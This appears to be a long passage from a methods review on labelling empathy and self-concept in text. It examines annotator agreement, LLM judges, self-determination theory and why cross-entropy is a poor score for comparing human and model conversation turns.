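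Training a model on another task first rarely produced a statistically significant improvement, and more often lowered its score. For example, a model trained first to predict the news ratings scored lower on 15 of the other 17 tasks, the same on one and higher on one. For condolences, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.43 to 0.31. On forum replies, the F1 score for detecting whether the writer conveys an understanding of the other person's feelings fell from 0.63 to 0.56. Many of the other losses were only 0.01 or 0.02 and could be due to chance. The one gain was in predicting distress, which the same participants had reported about the same articles.

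These models also had an advantage over Furniturewala and colleagues' classifier, since they received further training on the second task before the test. The classifier was trained on news reactions and then applied to chat without further training.

To find out why some pairs worked better than others, two of the researchers scored every task from 1 to 5 on how precisely its creators had defined empathy, how directly the labels corresponded to that definition, and how likely the setting was to bring out empathy. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the change in performance from these scores and from practical features such as the amount of data. Finally, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and recorded how much the model's R² (the share of variation it accounts for) fell. A large fall means the predictions depended heavily on that feature.

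| Feature of the pair of tasks | Fall in R² when shuffled |
|---|---|
| Precision of the definition | 0.399 |
| Link between labels and definition | 0.292 |
| Source of the data, such as Reddit or Twitter | 0.228 |
| Language setting, such as conversation or essay | 0.176 |
| How likely the setting was to bring out empathy | 0.105 |
| Number of examples | 0.028 |
| Similarity of the texts | 0.001 |

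The precision of the definition predicted transfer much better than the number of examples or the similarity of the texts did. The precision scores are subjective, but the two researchers agreed closely on them, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86. Lahnala and colleagues conclude that researchers should define empathy as several specific components and label each one directly.

A precise definition doesn't guarantee transfer, though. The news ratings averaged 5.0 for their definition and 4.5 for the link to their labels, among the highest scores in the study, but training on them helped with almost no other task. The news data also warrants some caution because Lahnala and colleagues' model predicted the empathy ratings with a correlation of 0.92. That is hard to reconcile with the much lower correlations of 0.404 and 0.629 that other researchers obtained on such data.

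### Feeling empathy and expressing it

One reason labels might not carry over is that the writer, the recipient and an onlooker perceive different things. In *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) collected all three views of the same conversations. Working in pairs, 75 crowd workers held 500 text chats about articles from Buechel and colleagues' collection. Before each chat, both workers read the article, rated their feelings on Batson's scale and wrote a short essay. Afterwards, they rated each other's empathy from 1 to 7. Three workers then rated the empathy of each turn.

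The three kinds of label were at best weakly correlated. Self-reported empathy had a correlation of 0.125 with the partner's rating for the person who started the chat, and 0.35 for the other person. Observers' ratings of turns had a correlation of 0.13 with partners' ratings and no significant correlation with self-reports. Timing explains some of this, because people rated their feelings about the article before the conversation began. A classifier trained on those self-reports therefore learns to predict feelings that were reported before the conversation.

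Omitaomu and colleagues also trained models to predict each label. In 2024, Giorgi and colleagues set similar tasks for competing teams, using an extended version of the data with a new test set. The table shows the highest correlation between predicted and actual ratings in each study. The organisers' own models are included.

| Label | Text used for the prediction | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
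| Observers' rating of a turn | Chat | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Writer's report of a feeling | Essay | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Partner's rating after the chat | Chat | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Observers' ratings are the easiest to predict, probably because they, like the classifier's, are based only on the text. The partners' ratings were nearly unpredictable, and in 2024 no team's correlation was statistically significant. A high correlation with observers' ratings therefore doesn't mean that a classifier measures how a reply felt to the person who received it.

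The observers also did not agree very well with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for empathy was 0.274, the lowest of the four qualities they rated. The researchers could raise alpha above 0.7 for every quality by filtering out deviant ratings and changing how they averaged the statistic, but they called this "alpha hacking" and left the choice to other users of the data.

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between feeling and expression in a much larger experiment. The 968 participants each had three conversations in which they were asked to support a language model playing someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. After each conversation, they rated how much they had empathised, shown understanding and encouraged the other person to say more. A language model scored the same conversations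 for three desirable behaviours (validating emotions, demonstrating understanding and encouraging elaboration) and three undesirable ones (giving unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to oneself).

The participants' ratings of their own performance were almost unrelated to these scores. R² was 0.001 for overall empathy, below 0.001 for showing understanding and 0.027 for encouraging the other person to say more. In 87% of self-ratings, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge found that they had done so effectively in only 9% of cases. Trait empathy questionnaires were no more closely related to the scores, with R² between 0.000 and 0.004. These results call for caution about any measure trained to predict a person's questionnaire score from their writing, such as the Facebook-based empathy model in Giorgi and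 colleagues' 2023 study of chatbots.

A classifier trained on self-reports may therefore be learning to detect something other than expressed empathy. A high score would then mean that the text resembles what people write when they feel moved, which may not be what a reader finds comforting. Colin may have felt awful for Ruth even though he typed only four words, and someone good at consoling people may have felt nothing while writing a longer message.

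But the experiment doesn't prove that Buechel and colleagues' labels are useless. Its participants rated their own performance as supporters, while Buechel and colleagues asked about six specific feelings. Most of the self-ratings were also high, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict. And the participants were consoling a language model that was playing a role, so their empathy may have been partly acted.

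The behaviour scores also reflect a particular idea of good support. An offer like "drinks later?" fits none of the six behaviours, although the researchers count showing that one is available as a form of empathy in their own catalogue of what participants wrote. The scores do correspond to other people's judgements of empathy. When 150 new participants read pairs of conversations and picked the more empathic one, they chose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time if the scores differed by 5 points, on an overall scale from -12 to 12, and 93% of the time if they differed by 10. When the difference was 1 point, they were practically guessing.

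### Experts, crowds and language models as raters

When a label describes the empathy a text expresses, it depends on who reads the text. Kumar and colleagues' 2025 study compared ratings from three communication experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three large language models on 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions from four existing or new rating schemes. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements on a scale more than small ones.

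The experts agreed with each other at a median of 0.58 over the 21 questions. Agreement with the experts' median rating was 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used for the main comparison, and 0.33 for the crowd. The model's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it rates better than an expert, because the median of three experts' ratings is steadier than one expert's and so easier to agree with. The experts also had little or no joint training in applying the questions, and could probably have agreed more closely with practice.

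Agreement varied greatly from question to question.

| What raters judged | Experts with each other (median) | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the other person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Expressing warmth, compassion or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Making the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
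| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Raters agreed most on behaviour that is visible in the words, such as asking a question, and less when they had to guess at someone's intentions or feelings. The crowd did well on warmth, compassion and concern. This is the part of empathy closest to what Batson's six items measure, so crowd labels may be good enough for measuring it. Gemini did badly at recognising when a reply dismisses someone's emotions, which is a serious weakness in a judge that has to notice cold replies.

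One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the other three thought the remark validated emotions, encouraged elaboration or demonstrated understanding. Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect the crowd workers gave supporters credit for meaning well.

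The study also shows why F1 scores are a poor way to report such agreement. On a scale with several points, an F1 score treats a rating that is one point off as entirely wrong. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the scale into "yes" and "no", but the score then depends on the cut-off they choose. On the question of whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, the F1 score between the experts and the crowd ranged from 0.45 to 0.947 on the same ratings, depending on the cut-off. This is another reason to want to know the cut-off behind the 0.71.

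Researchers now often use an LLM judge where they would once have trained a classifier. A typical example is *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), which uses GPT-4o to rate counselling replies from 1 to 5, after a comparison of five candidate judges with human ratings. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's empathy scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average human rating, and the model didn't noticeably favour its own replies.

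*What Users Cannot See* (2026) tested judges on three qualities of emotional support, "soothe", "reframe" and "endorse". Two experts agreed well on "soothe" (kappa 0.80) and "reframe" (0.69), but less on "endorse" (0.40). Two LLM judges, versions of Qwen and Claude, had agreement of between 0.63 and 0.72 with the average expert rating on all three. A judge can agree fairly well with the average even when the experts disagree with each other, so studies should also report the agreement between experts.

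LLM judges can also rate good replies so highly that the scores don't distinguish between them. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one GPT model's dialogues an average of 5 out of 5 for general empathy and nearly 5 for everything else it rated. Crowd workers did not give the same dialogues perfect scores, though their ratings correlated moderately or strongly with the judge's for most of the other models tested. This problem is likely to be common in comparisons with people, because *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that readers tend to rate models' replies as more empathic than human ones. If a judge gives nearly every model reply full marks, its scores can't show whether one model is closer to a person than another.

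Agreement with experts may not be the right goal. For some of the conversations, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had sought support. On six of the nine questions with such ratings, the crowd came closer to the support seekers (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). The researchers caution that the crowd and the support seekers may have agreed only because both rated generously. But it is also possible that Ruth was happy with Colin's "drinks later?" and that an expert would have marked him down for not asking how she felt.

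## How self-concept is annotated in text messages

To measure self-concept, Furniturewala and colleagues paid outsiders to label text messages for autonomy, competence and relatedness, whereas the labels for the empathy classifier came from the people who wrote the texts. The researchers cite no theory for these three qualities, but the names match the three basic psychological needs in self-determination theory, an account of human motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan.

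### Needs and beliefs about oneself

According to self-determination theory, people need to feel that they act of their own will (autonomy), are effective at what they do (competence) and are connected to others (relatedness). A candidate must meet several objective criteria to count as a need in the theory (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020). Psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century named needs much more freely.

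*Social, Spatial, and Self-Presence as Predictors of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction* (2026) defines autonomy as the need to experience volition and self-endorsed behaviour, which is different from independence. If Ruth is happy for Colin to rewrite her CV, she is acting autonomously even though she relies on him. If she struggles on alone because she is ashamed to ask, she is independent but may not feel autonomous. Autonomy also has a special place in the theory because, as Varshney (2020) points out in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, people can feel competent and connected while someone else controls what they do.

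Psychologists usually use the term "self-concept" differently, to mean the beliefs a person has about themselves. For example, Ruth may believe that she is shy, a loyal friend and bad at interviews. Such beliefs vary from person to person, whereas the theory holds that everyone has the same three needs. Ruth's belief about interviews may be a sign that her need for competence is unmet, but she would have that need whatever she believed.

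The best support for the label "self-concept" comes from the questionnaires psychologists use to measure how well people's needs are met. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reprints one that includes "Often, I do not feel very competent" and "I feel like I can pretty much be myself in my daily situations". Anyone who agrees with these statements is expressing a belief about themselves, so a text message with a similar statement reveals part of the writer's self-concept. The argument is weaker for relatedness, because items such as "People in my life care about me" and "I really like the people I interact with" are at least as much about other people. The three labels also miss most of what people believe about themselves, such as Ruth's shyness. "Expressions of autonomy, competence and relatedness" would be a more accurate name.

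Another difference is that people answer questionnaires about themselves, while strangers label the text messages. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of how computer science students respond to tutors they believe to be human or AI, the students rated their experience of all three needs after each session. The researchers dropped one item about closeness to instructors because a single session was too short for a close relationship to develop. A stranger labeling one text message has much less information than these students had.

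### The BOLT labels

Furniturewala and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label 10,956 messages, about 3% of the BOLT corpus, for the presence of each quality, using an interface that gave positive and negative examples. The researchers then fine-tuned the same language model they had used for empathy, with one pass through the data instead of four. The classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.83.

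This classifier has a clear advantage over the empathy classifier because it was trained on the same kind of casual messages that it later scored. It is less well suited to the researchers' second dataset, in which crowd workers negotiate over goods from the classified-ads site Craigslist, because an offer such as "I can do $40" looks like a statement of competence.

The labels are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many workers read each message, how often they agreed, or what guidelines and examples they saw. Without the examples, it isn't clear what "negative" means. A negative example of competence could be a message that has nothing to do with competence, or one that expresses a lack of it, such as "I'm useless at this". If workers marked any message about competence as positive, the classifier would put "I'm useless at this" in the same class as "I'm great at this".

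The paper also gives no separate scores for the three labels, so an average of 0.83 could come from three scores of 0.83 or from scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.59. Furniturewala and colleagues don't appear to have released the labelled messages, so other researchers can't fill in these gaps.

They also don't report how common each label was, which makes the F1 score hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the messages that express competence and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The table shows its results on two sets of 1,000 messages.

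| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that express competence | 500 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The classifier has the same error rates in both sets, but its F1 score falls by almost half because there are many more chances for false alarms in the second set. A score of 0.83 would therefore be impressive for a label that applies to one message in 20. But as with empathy, a program that flagged every message would also score 0.83 if the label applied to 71% of them.

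The researchers took both the labelled messages and some of the conversations for their later experiment from BOLT, and they don't say whether they kept the two apart. If they didn't, the classifier may have been trained on some of the reference turns and their correct labels, but it can't have been trained on any of the model's turns.

### Better-documented schemes

Other researchers have labelled similar qualities and described their methods in much more detail. Choi, Aiello and colleagues (2020) also used crowd workers in *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, but their labels describe interactions between people: knowledge, power, status, trust, support, romance, similarity, identity, fun and conflict. They took 8,691 sentences from Reddit comments, film scripts and the emails of the energy company Enron. Each had 6 to 20 words, including at least one first- or second-person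 pronoun.

The workers first read definitions of all ten dimensions, with three to five examples of each. Three workers then labelled each sentence, and they could see the sentences before and after it. The researchers mixed in test sentences with known answers and excluded anyone who got 40% or more of them wrong.

Even so, agreement was only moderate, with a fuzzy kappa (a version of kappa that allows several labels per text) of 0.45. This was measured on the test sentences, which were variations on the examples in the instructions, so agreement on ordinary sentences may well have been lower. The workers reached no consensus on any dimension for 41% of all sentences. Many of these were opinions or trivia, such as a remark about a chinchilla that attacks the vacuum cleaner. Everyday text messages probably contain many similar remarks, which seem hard to label for autonomy or competence.

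Choi and colleagues reported results for each dimension separately as AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random sentence with the label higher than a random sentence without it. Guessing gives 0.5, however common the label is. The AUC of one of their models ranged from 0.75 for identity to 0.98 for romance, a difference that an average would have hidden. They left out sentences for which just one worker had chosen the dimension, so they tested their models only on fairly clear cases. Their labels also don't distinguish between giving support and acknowledging it, so "I'm here for you" and "thanks for being there" could both count as support.

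*A Computational Framework to Identify Self-Aspects in Text* (Caporusso, Purver and Pollak, 2025) proposes categories that are closer to self-concept. They include the Self as Agent (the experience of being active and in control), the Social Self (the self in relation to other people) and the Narrative Self (people's memories and stories of who they are). The Narrative Self overlaps most with self-concept as psychologists usually understand it. The work is a doctoral proposal and the list of categories is unfinished, but the researchers plan to give each category a definition, a positive and a negative example, and notes.

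In a pilot study, Caporusso and colleagues labelled 1,473 diary entries for the Social Self, partly by hand and partly with a language model. Cohen's kappa between the human annotators was 0.80. A simple classifier based on LIWC word counts reached a macro F1 of 0.83, the same as the BOLT classifier. The two scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that the classifiers are equally good. But the diary score is easier to interpret, because Caporusso and colleagues report how well the annotators agreed and describe the label as relatively balanced. They chose the Social Self partly because annotators agreed on it, so other categories may be harder.

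Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, start from self-determination theory but label something different, namely how far people support each other's needs. *Interpersonal Behaviors Questionnaire (IBQ) applied to parenting of emerging adults* measures such support by asking people whether, for example, their parents "give me the freedom to make my own choices". Jiang and colleagues looked for it in the messages of 36 couples, who answered personal questions in a group chat with a chatbot. Two experienced coders rated support for the partner's autonomy, competence and relatedness from 0 to 3, agreeing with a kappa of at least 0.8. They rated whole phases of a conversation, so they had far more text to judge from than a single message.

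The coders rated the depth of support instead of counting supportive remarks, because longer conversations contain more of them. Length could still affect the ratings, since the top level requires highly personal or emotionally rich support, which is hard to give in a few words.

The study also suggests that such labels shouldn't replace asking people how they feel. Couples with a warm, encouraging chatbot gave each other more relatedness support than couples whose chatbot only asked the questions, but the type of chatbot had no significant effect on participants' ratings of how well their own needs were met. This evidence is weak because the ratings were already high at the start, averaging 5.76 out of 7, and the study was too small to detect modest effects reliably.

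*Competence* can also refer to a judgement of someone else. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) labelled more than 1,600 pairs for trust, sociability and competence. Each pair is a sentence and a person or group it mentions. If Colin tells a friend that Ruth is brilliant at her job, he expresses a view of her competence, which may differ from her own.

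Suppose Colin offers to rewrite Ruth's CV and she answers, "I'll sort it out myself, don't worry". The table shows how annotators would probably label her message under each scheme.

| Scheme | Probable labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Furniturewala and colleagues | Autonomy, perhaps competence | She makes her own decision and implies that she can manage |
| Choi and colleagues | Support or nothing | "Don't worry" is reassuring, but none of the ten dimensions covers self-reliance |
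| Caporusso and colleagues | Self as Agent, perhaps Social Self | She presents herself as in control, and she responds to Colin's concern |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0 for autonomy and competence, 0 or 1 for relatedness | She offers Colin a little warmth but doesn't support his choices or abilities |
| Ayesh and colleagues | Perhaps competence, with Ruth as the target | She suggests that she is capable |

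Ruth's message could therefore count as a clear case of autonomy in one scheme and score zero for autonomy in another, even if no annotator made a mistake. None of the schemes captures her reasons. She may want to do the work herself, or she may feel guilty about taking up Colin's time. If she is acting out of guilt, her choice would not be very autonomous under self-determination theory.

### When a model writes "I can do it"

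In the experiment by Furniturewala and colleagues, the model writes in place of one of the speakers. If it writes "I'll sort it out myself" for Ruth, the "I" refers to Ruth. The classifier may correctly detect autonomy in the sentence, but it is the autonomy of the character the model is writing for. Researchers can still compare the model's turn with Ruth's own to see how the model portrays her. If Ruth turned the offer down and the model wrote "That would be amazing, thank you!", the model portrayed her as less self-reliant than she was.

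Self-concept is harder to annotate when a chatbot talks about itself. The chatbot in the couples' study told participants that it had been reading random internet articles and secretly rating people's playlists. Jiang and colleagues had designed it to make small personal disclosures so that couples would open up. An annotator could reasonably label these remarks as Narrative Self, but they reflect the chatbot's design and don't show that it has beliefs about itself.

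When a model writes "I can do that", it claims an ability, which someone can check by giving the model the task. Success would show that the claim is true, but not that the model feels effective or needs to feel that way. Self-determination theory is about human needs, and its evidence comes from people.

A researcher who is unsure what Ruth meant by "I'll sort it out myself" can ask her to rate how free and capable she felt, on a scale that psychologists have tested on many other people. No comparable check exists yet for a model, and giving it a questionnaire may not help. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues compared eight open models' answers to questionnaires about values and personality with profiles based on text the models generated, and concluded that questionnaires designed for humans give a misleading picture of models.

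## Scoring a pair of turns with cross-entropy and other measures

After a classifier has rated both turns, the researcher needs a single number for how far apart they are. Furniturewala and colleagues used cross-entropy for empathy, self-concept, politeness and signs of negotiation. Cross-entropy is a common measure for training classifiers, but it has some odd effects when used to compare two turns, and several of these effects favour models that write blandly.

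### What the score contains

Cross-entropy has this formula:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's output for the human turn and $q$ is its output for the model's turn. The sum runs over the possible answers, which for empathy are "yes" and "no". Suppose the classifier gives the human turn an empathy probability of 0.8 and the model's turn 0.6, so that $p$ = (0.8, 0.2) and $q$ = (0.6, 0.4). With natural logarithms, the score is

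$$-(0.8 \log 0.6 + 0.2 \log 0.4) \approx 0.409 + 0.183 = 0.592$$

Most of this would remain if the model had copied the human turn word for word, because cross-entropy is the sum of two quantities:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the human turn, which measures how undecided the classifier is about it. The other part, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the two outputs differ and is zero when they are the same. In the example, the entropy is 0.500 and the KL divergence is 0.092, so about 85% of the score does not depend on the language model.

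A lower cross-entropy is meant to indicate closer alignment, yet two identical turns can score higher than two different ones. This is because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the classifier's output for the human turn, which is highest when the classifier is split evenly. Two identical turns with an empathy probability of 0.5 score 0.693, while a human turn at 0.99 and a model's turn at 0.9 score 0.127.

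This doesn't matter if a researcher only wants to rank two models on the same human turns, because both scores include the same entropy and the ranking depends only on the KL divergence. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), which is about training classifiers on the full spread of annotators' labels, trains with cross-entropy and evaluates with KL divergence because the two differ only by a constant.

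It does matter when the human turns are different, as in a comparison between two datasets or two traits. It also distorts percentages, which Furniturewala and colleagues use to summarise their results. If a new version of the model halved the KL divergence in the first example, from 0.092 to 0.046, the cross-entropy would fall from 0.592 to 0.546, and the reported improvement would be only 8%.

Cross-entropy also treats errors in the two directions differently. Colin's reply to Ruth had an empathy probability of 0.40 and the model's had 0.75, which gives a score of 0.947. The curt reply at 0.05 is also 0.35 away from Colin's, but it scores 1.229. The scores differ because the logarithm penalises any output close to 0 or 1 when the human turn is in the middle, not because coldness is penalised more than gushing. If Colin's reply had been at 0.60, a very warm reply at 0.95 would have scored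 1.229 and a cool one at 0.25 would have scored 0.947.

### How a bland model can win

Suppose the classifier assigns an empathy probability of 1 to half of the human turns and 0 to the other half. A bland model writes replies that the classifier always scores at 0.5. Each reply then has a cross-entropy of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$, so the model's average is also 0.693.

A more varied model writes clearly warm replies half the time and clearly neutral ones the other half, with classifier outputs of 0.99 and 0.01. It does so at random, so it matches the human turn only half the time. A match scores 0.010 and a mismatch scores 4.605, for an average of about 2.31. That is more than three times as bad as the bland model's average, even though the varied model's mix of warm and neutral replies is almost the same as people's. It would have to match the human turn more than 85% of the time to beat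 the bland model.

The varied model does console people at the wrong moments, but the bland model is no better at telling when to console. It scores better only because its replies always show a middling level of sympathy. A weather forecaster who has no idea whether it will rain should say 50%, but the level of sympathy in a reply isn't a probability, so keeping it in the middle isn't an honest way to express uncertainty.

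If a model can't predict which human turns will show a trait, its best constant score is the trait's frequency. For example, if 20% of the human turns are empathic, the model gets its lowest possible average cross-entropy, 0.500, when the classifier gives every one of its turns an empathy score of 0.2.

Real models may well benefit from a score that favours uniformity. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people work through 165 customer-service-style tasks with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 language models playing the customer. The models were too cooperative, too uniform in style, and lacked realistic frustration. Such a score would therefore hide one of the main differences between these models and people.

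### Scoring lists of markers

For politeness, Furniturewala and colleagues didn't use a single probability. They used ConvoKit's list of 21 markers, such as gratitude and apology. If each marker is either present (1) or absent (0), the usual way to apply cross-entropy is to score every marker separately and take the average:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_i \log m_i + (1-h_i)\log(1-m_i)\right]$$

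Here $n$ is the number of markers, and $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the entries for marker $i$ in the human turn and the model's turn. A marker that is present in both turns or absent from both adds nothing to the score. A marker present in only one turn requires the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity, so a single mismatch would make the score infinite.

Software avoids this by replacing 0 with a very small number, or by limiting how low the logarithm can go. TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.keras.backend.set_epsilon* gives a default of $10^{-7}$. The negative logarithm of that is 16.1, so with 21 markers one mismatch adds 16.1 divided by 21, or about 0.77. PyTorch instead stops the logarithm at -100. In scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, the small number was $10^{-15}$ in version 1.1 and is now the precision of the computer's numbers.

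| Software | Limit | Added by one mismatch in 21 markers |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow (Keras) | $10^{-7}$ | 0.77 |
| scikit-learn 1.1 | $10^{-15}$ | 1.64 |
| scikit-learn, current version | About $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ in double precision | 1.72 |
| PyTorch | Logarithm no lower than -100 | 4.76 |

The same two turns can therefore score 0.77 or 4.76 depending on the software. PyTorch's developers explain that they limit the value because an infinite one would cause trouble in training. That is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't help decide how large the penalty for a missing "thank you" should be. Furniturewala and colleagues don't report which limit they used or exactly how they applied the formula to the lists.

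With a fixed limit, the score is the number of mismatched markers multiplied by a constant. The constant cancels out when researchers calculate a percentage change, so the choice of limit wouldn't affect those results. But the raw politeness score depends on the limit, so it can't be compared with the empathy score or with another study's score. A mismatch also adds more to the score when the list of markers is shorter. Furniturewala and colleagues measured negotiation with eight cues, including claims, premises, comparisons and references to the past or future. If they coded these as present or absent, a limit of $10^{-7}$ would make each mismatch add 2.01 to the score, more than two and a half times as much as a mismatch in politeness.

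Marker lists also favour blandness, because a model scores better by showing no politeness than by being polite in a different way from the human. Suppose an apology is the only marker in the human turn. A model's reply with no markers has one mismatch and scores 0.77. A reply that expresses gratitude instead has two mismatches, the missing apology and the added gratitude, and gets a worse score of 1.54.

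### The case for cross-entropy

In an appendix, Furniturewala and colleagues defend their use of cross-entropy. They describe their lists as "largely all n-dimensional one-hot encoded vectors" and compare the task to ordinary classification, where minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising likelihood.

A one-hot vector contains a single 1, and every other entry is 0. If a program classifies photos as cat, dog or horse, the label for a dog is (0, 1, 0). For a photo of a dog, cross-entropy is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to "dog". Cross-entropy falls as the program assigns more probability to the right answers, so minimising it is the same as maximising likelihood.

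Marker lists don't have this form, because a turn can contain several markers or none. Colin's "Sorry, could you maybe rework the ending?" had three. Conversational Featurizer lists 21 markers, some of which almost always appear with another. For example, it has separate entries for first-person words anywhere in a message and at the start of a sentence, so "I think so" could match both. The self-concept classifier has a similar problem, since a message can express autonomy, competence and relatedness at once.

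The one-hot formula, $-\sum h_i \log m_i$, gives absurd results for such lists because it counts only the markers in the human turn. A model that used all 21 markers in every reply would get a perfect score of 0 whatever the person wrote, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Every model would also score 0 whenever the human turn had no markers. Rescaling each list to add up to 1 doesn't solve the problem. Two identical turns with one marker each would score 0, but two with three markers each would score 1.10 (the logarithm of 3). Scoring each marker separately avoids these results, but the argument about one-hot vectors no longer applies.

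The comparison with classification has a more basic flaw that would remain even if every list were one-hot. When researchers train a classifier, $q$ is its prediction about the text that $p$ labels, but when they compare two turns, $p$ and $q$ describe different texts. The language model has written a reply to Ruth, but it hasn't predicted how likely Colin's reply is to be empathic, so there is no likelihood to maximise.

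A researcher could get such a prediction by having the model write 100 replies to Ruth's message. If 60 were empathic, $q$ = (0.6, 0.4) would be a forecast, and cross-entropy would be a reasonable way to score it against what Colin did. This would also greatly reduce the blandness problem, since the model could express uncertainty by writing some warm replies and some neutral ones.

### Other ways to compare two turns

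The simplest alternative is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Another is the KL divergence without the entropy, which gives identical turns a score of 0 but can still become infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each output with the midpoint between them:

$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

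*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) used the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because, unlike KL divergence, it has an upper limit and gives the same result in both directions. Some researchers abbreviate both the divergence and the distance as JSD, so readers need to check which one a study reports. With natural logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 to 0.693.

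The table applies these measures to the earlier examples. The last two rows are averages over many turns.

| Human turn and model's turn | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 and 0.75 (Colin and the model) | 0.947 | 0.274 | 0.064 | 0.35 |
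| 0.40 and 0.05 (Colin and a curt reply) | 1.229 | 0.556 | 0.097 | 0.35 |
| Clear-cut human turns, bland model | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.50 |
| Clear-cut human turns, varied model | 2.308 | 2.308 | 0.334 | 0.50 |

All three alternatives correctly give the identical pair a score of 0. KL divergence leaves the bland model's advantage unchanged, because the entropy of a clear-cut human turn is already 0. Jensen-Shannon divergence still gives the bland model a better score, but by a smaller margin. It also removes the need for an arbitrary limit in marker lists, where one mismatch out of 21 would always add 0.033.

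The two models tie on absolute difference only because half of the human turns are empathic. If the share were 20%, a model that never showed empathy would have an average difference of 0.20, while one that showed it in a random 20% of its turns would have 0.32. This measure therefore favours a model that always does whatever is most common in the human turns.

In the LeWiDi competitions, programs predict how a group of annotators will divide over a text, for example how many will find it ironic. The competitions used to score these predictions with cross-entropy but replaced it in the third edition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that had found cross-entropy counterintuitive in several ways. Cross-entropy was better suited to that competition than it is to comparing two turns, because the programs in LeWiDi actually make forecasts.

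For yes/no labels, the organisers chose Manhattan distance, which is twice the absolute difference between the two probabilities of "yes". For ratings on a scale, they chose Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a classifier puts a human turn at 4 on a five-point politeness scale, a model's turn at 5 is 1 point away and a turn at 1 is 3 points away. Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the three ratings as unrelated categories and gives both pairs the maximum of 0.693. However, Leonardelli and colleagues point out that the largest possible Wasserstein distance can depend on the dataset, so scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

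### Comparing many turns at once

All of these measures score each pair of turns separately and then average the scores. Another approach is to calculate the correlation between the human and model scores over many pairs, as *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) does for qualities including sentiment and politeness. A high correlation means that the model tends to be warmer where people are warmer. The varied model from the earlier example would have a correlation of about 0. The bland model's score never changes, so its correlation would be undefined and it would get no advantage from being bland.

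But correlation ignores constant differences. If four human turns score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for warmth, and the model's turns score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is 1 even though the model scores 0.2 higher every time. Models tend to be warmer than people, and a researcher who used only correlation could miss that.

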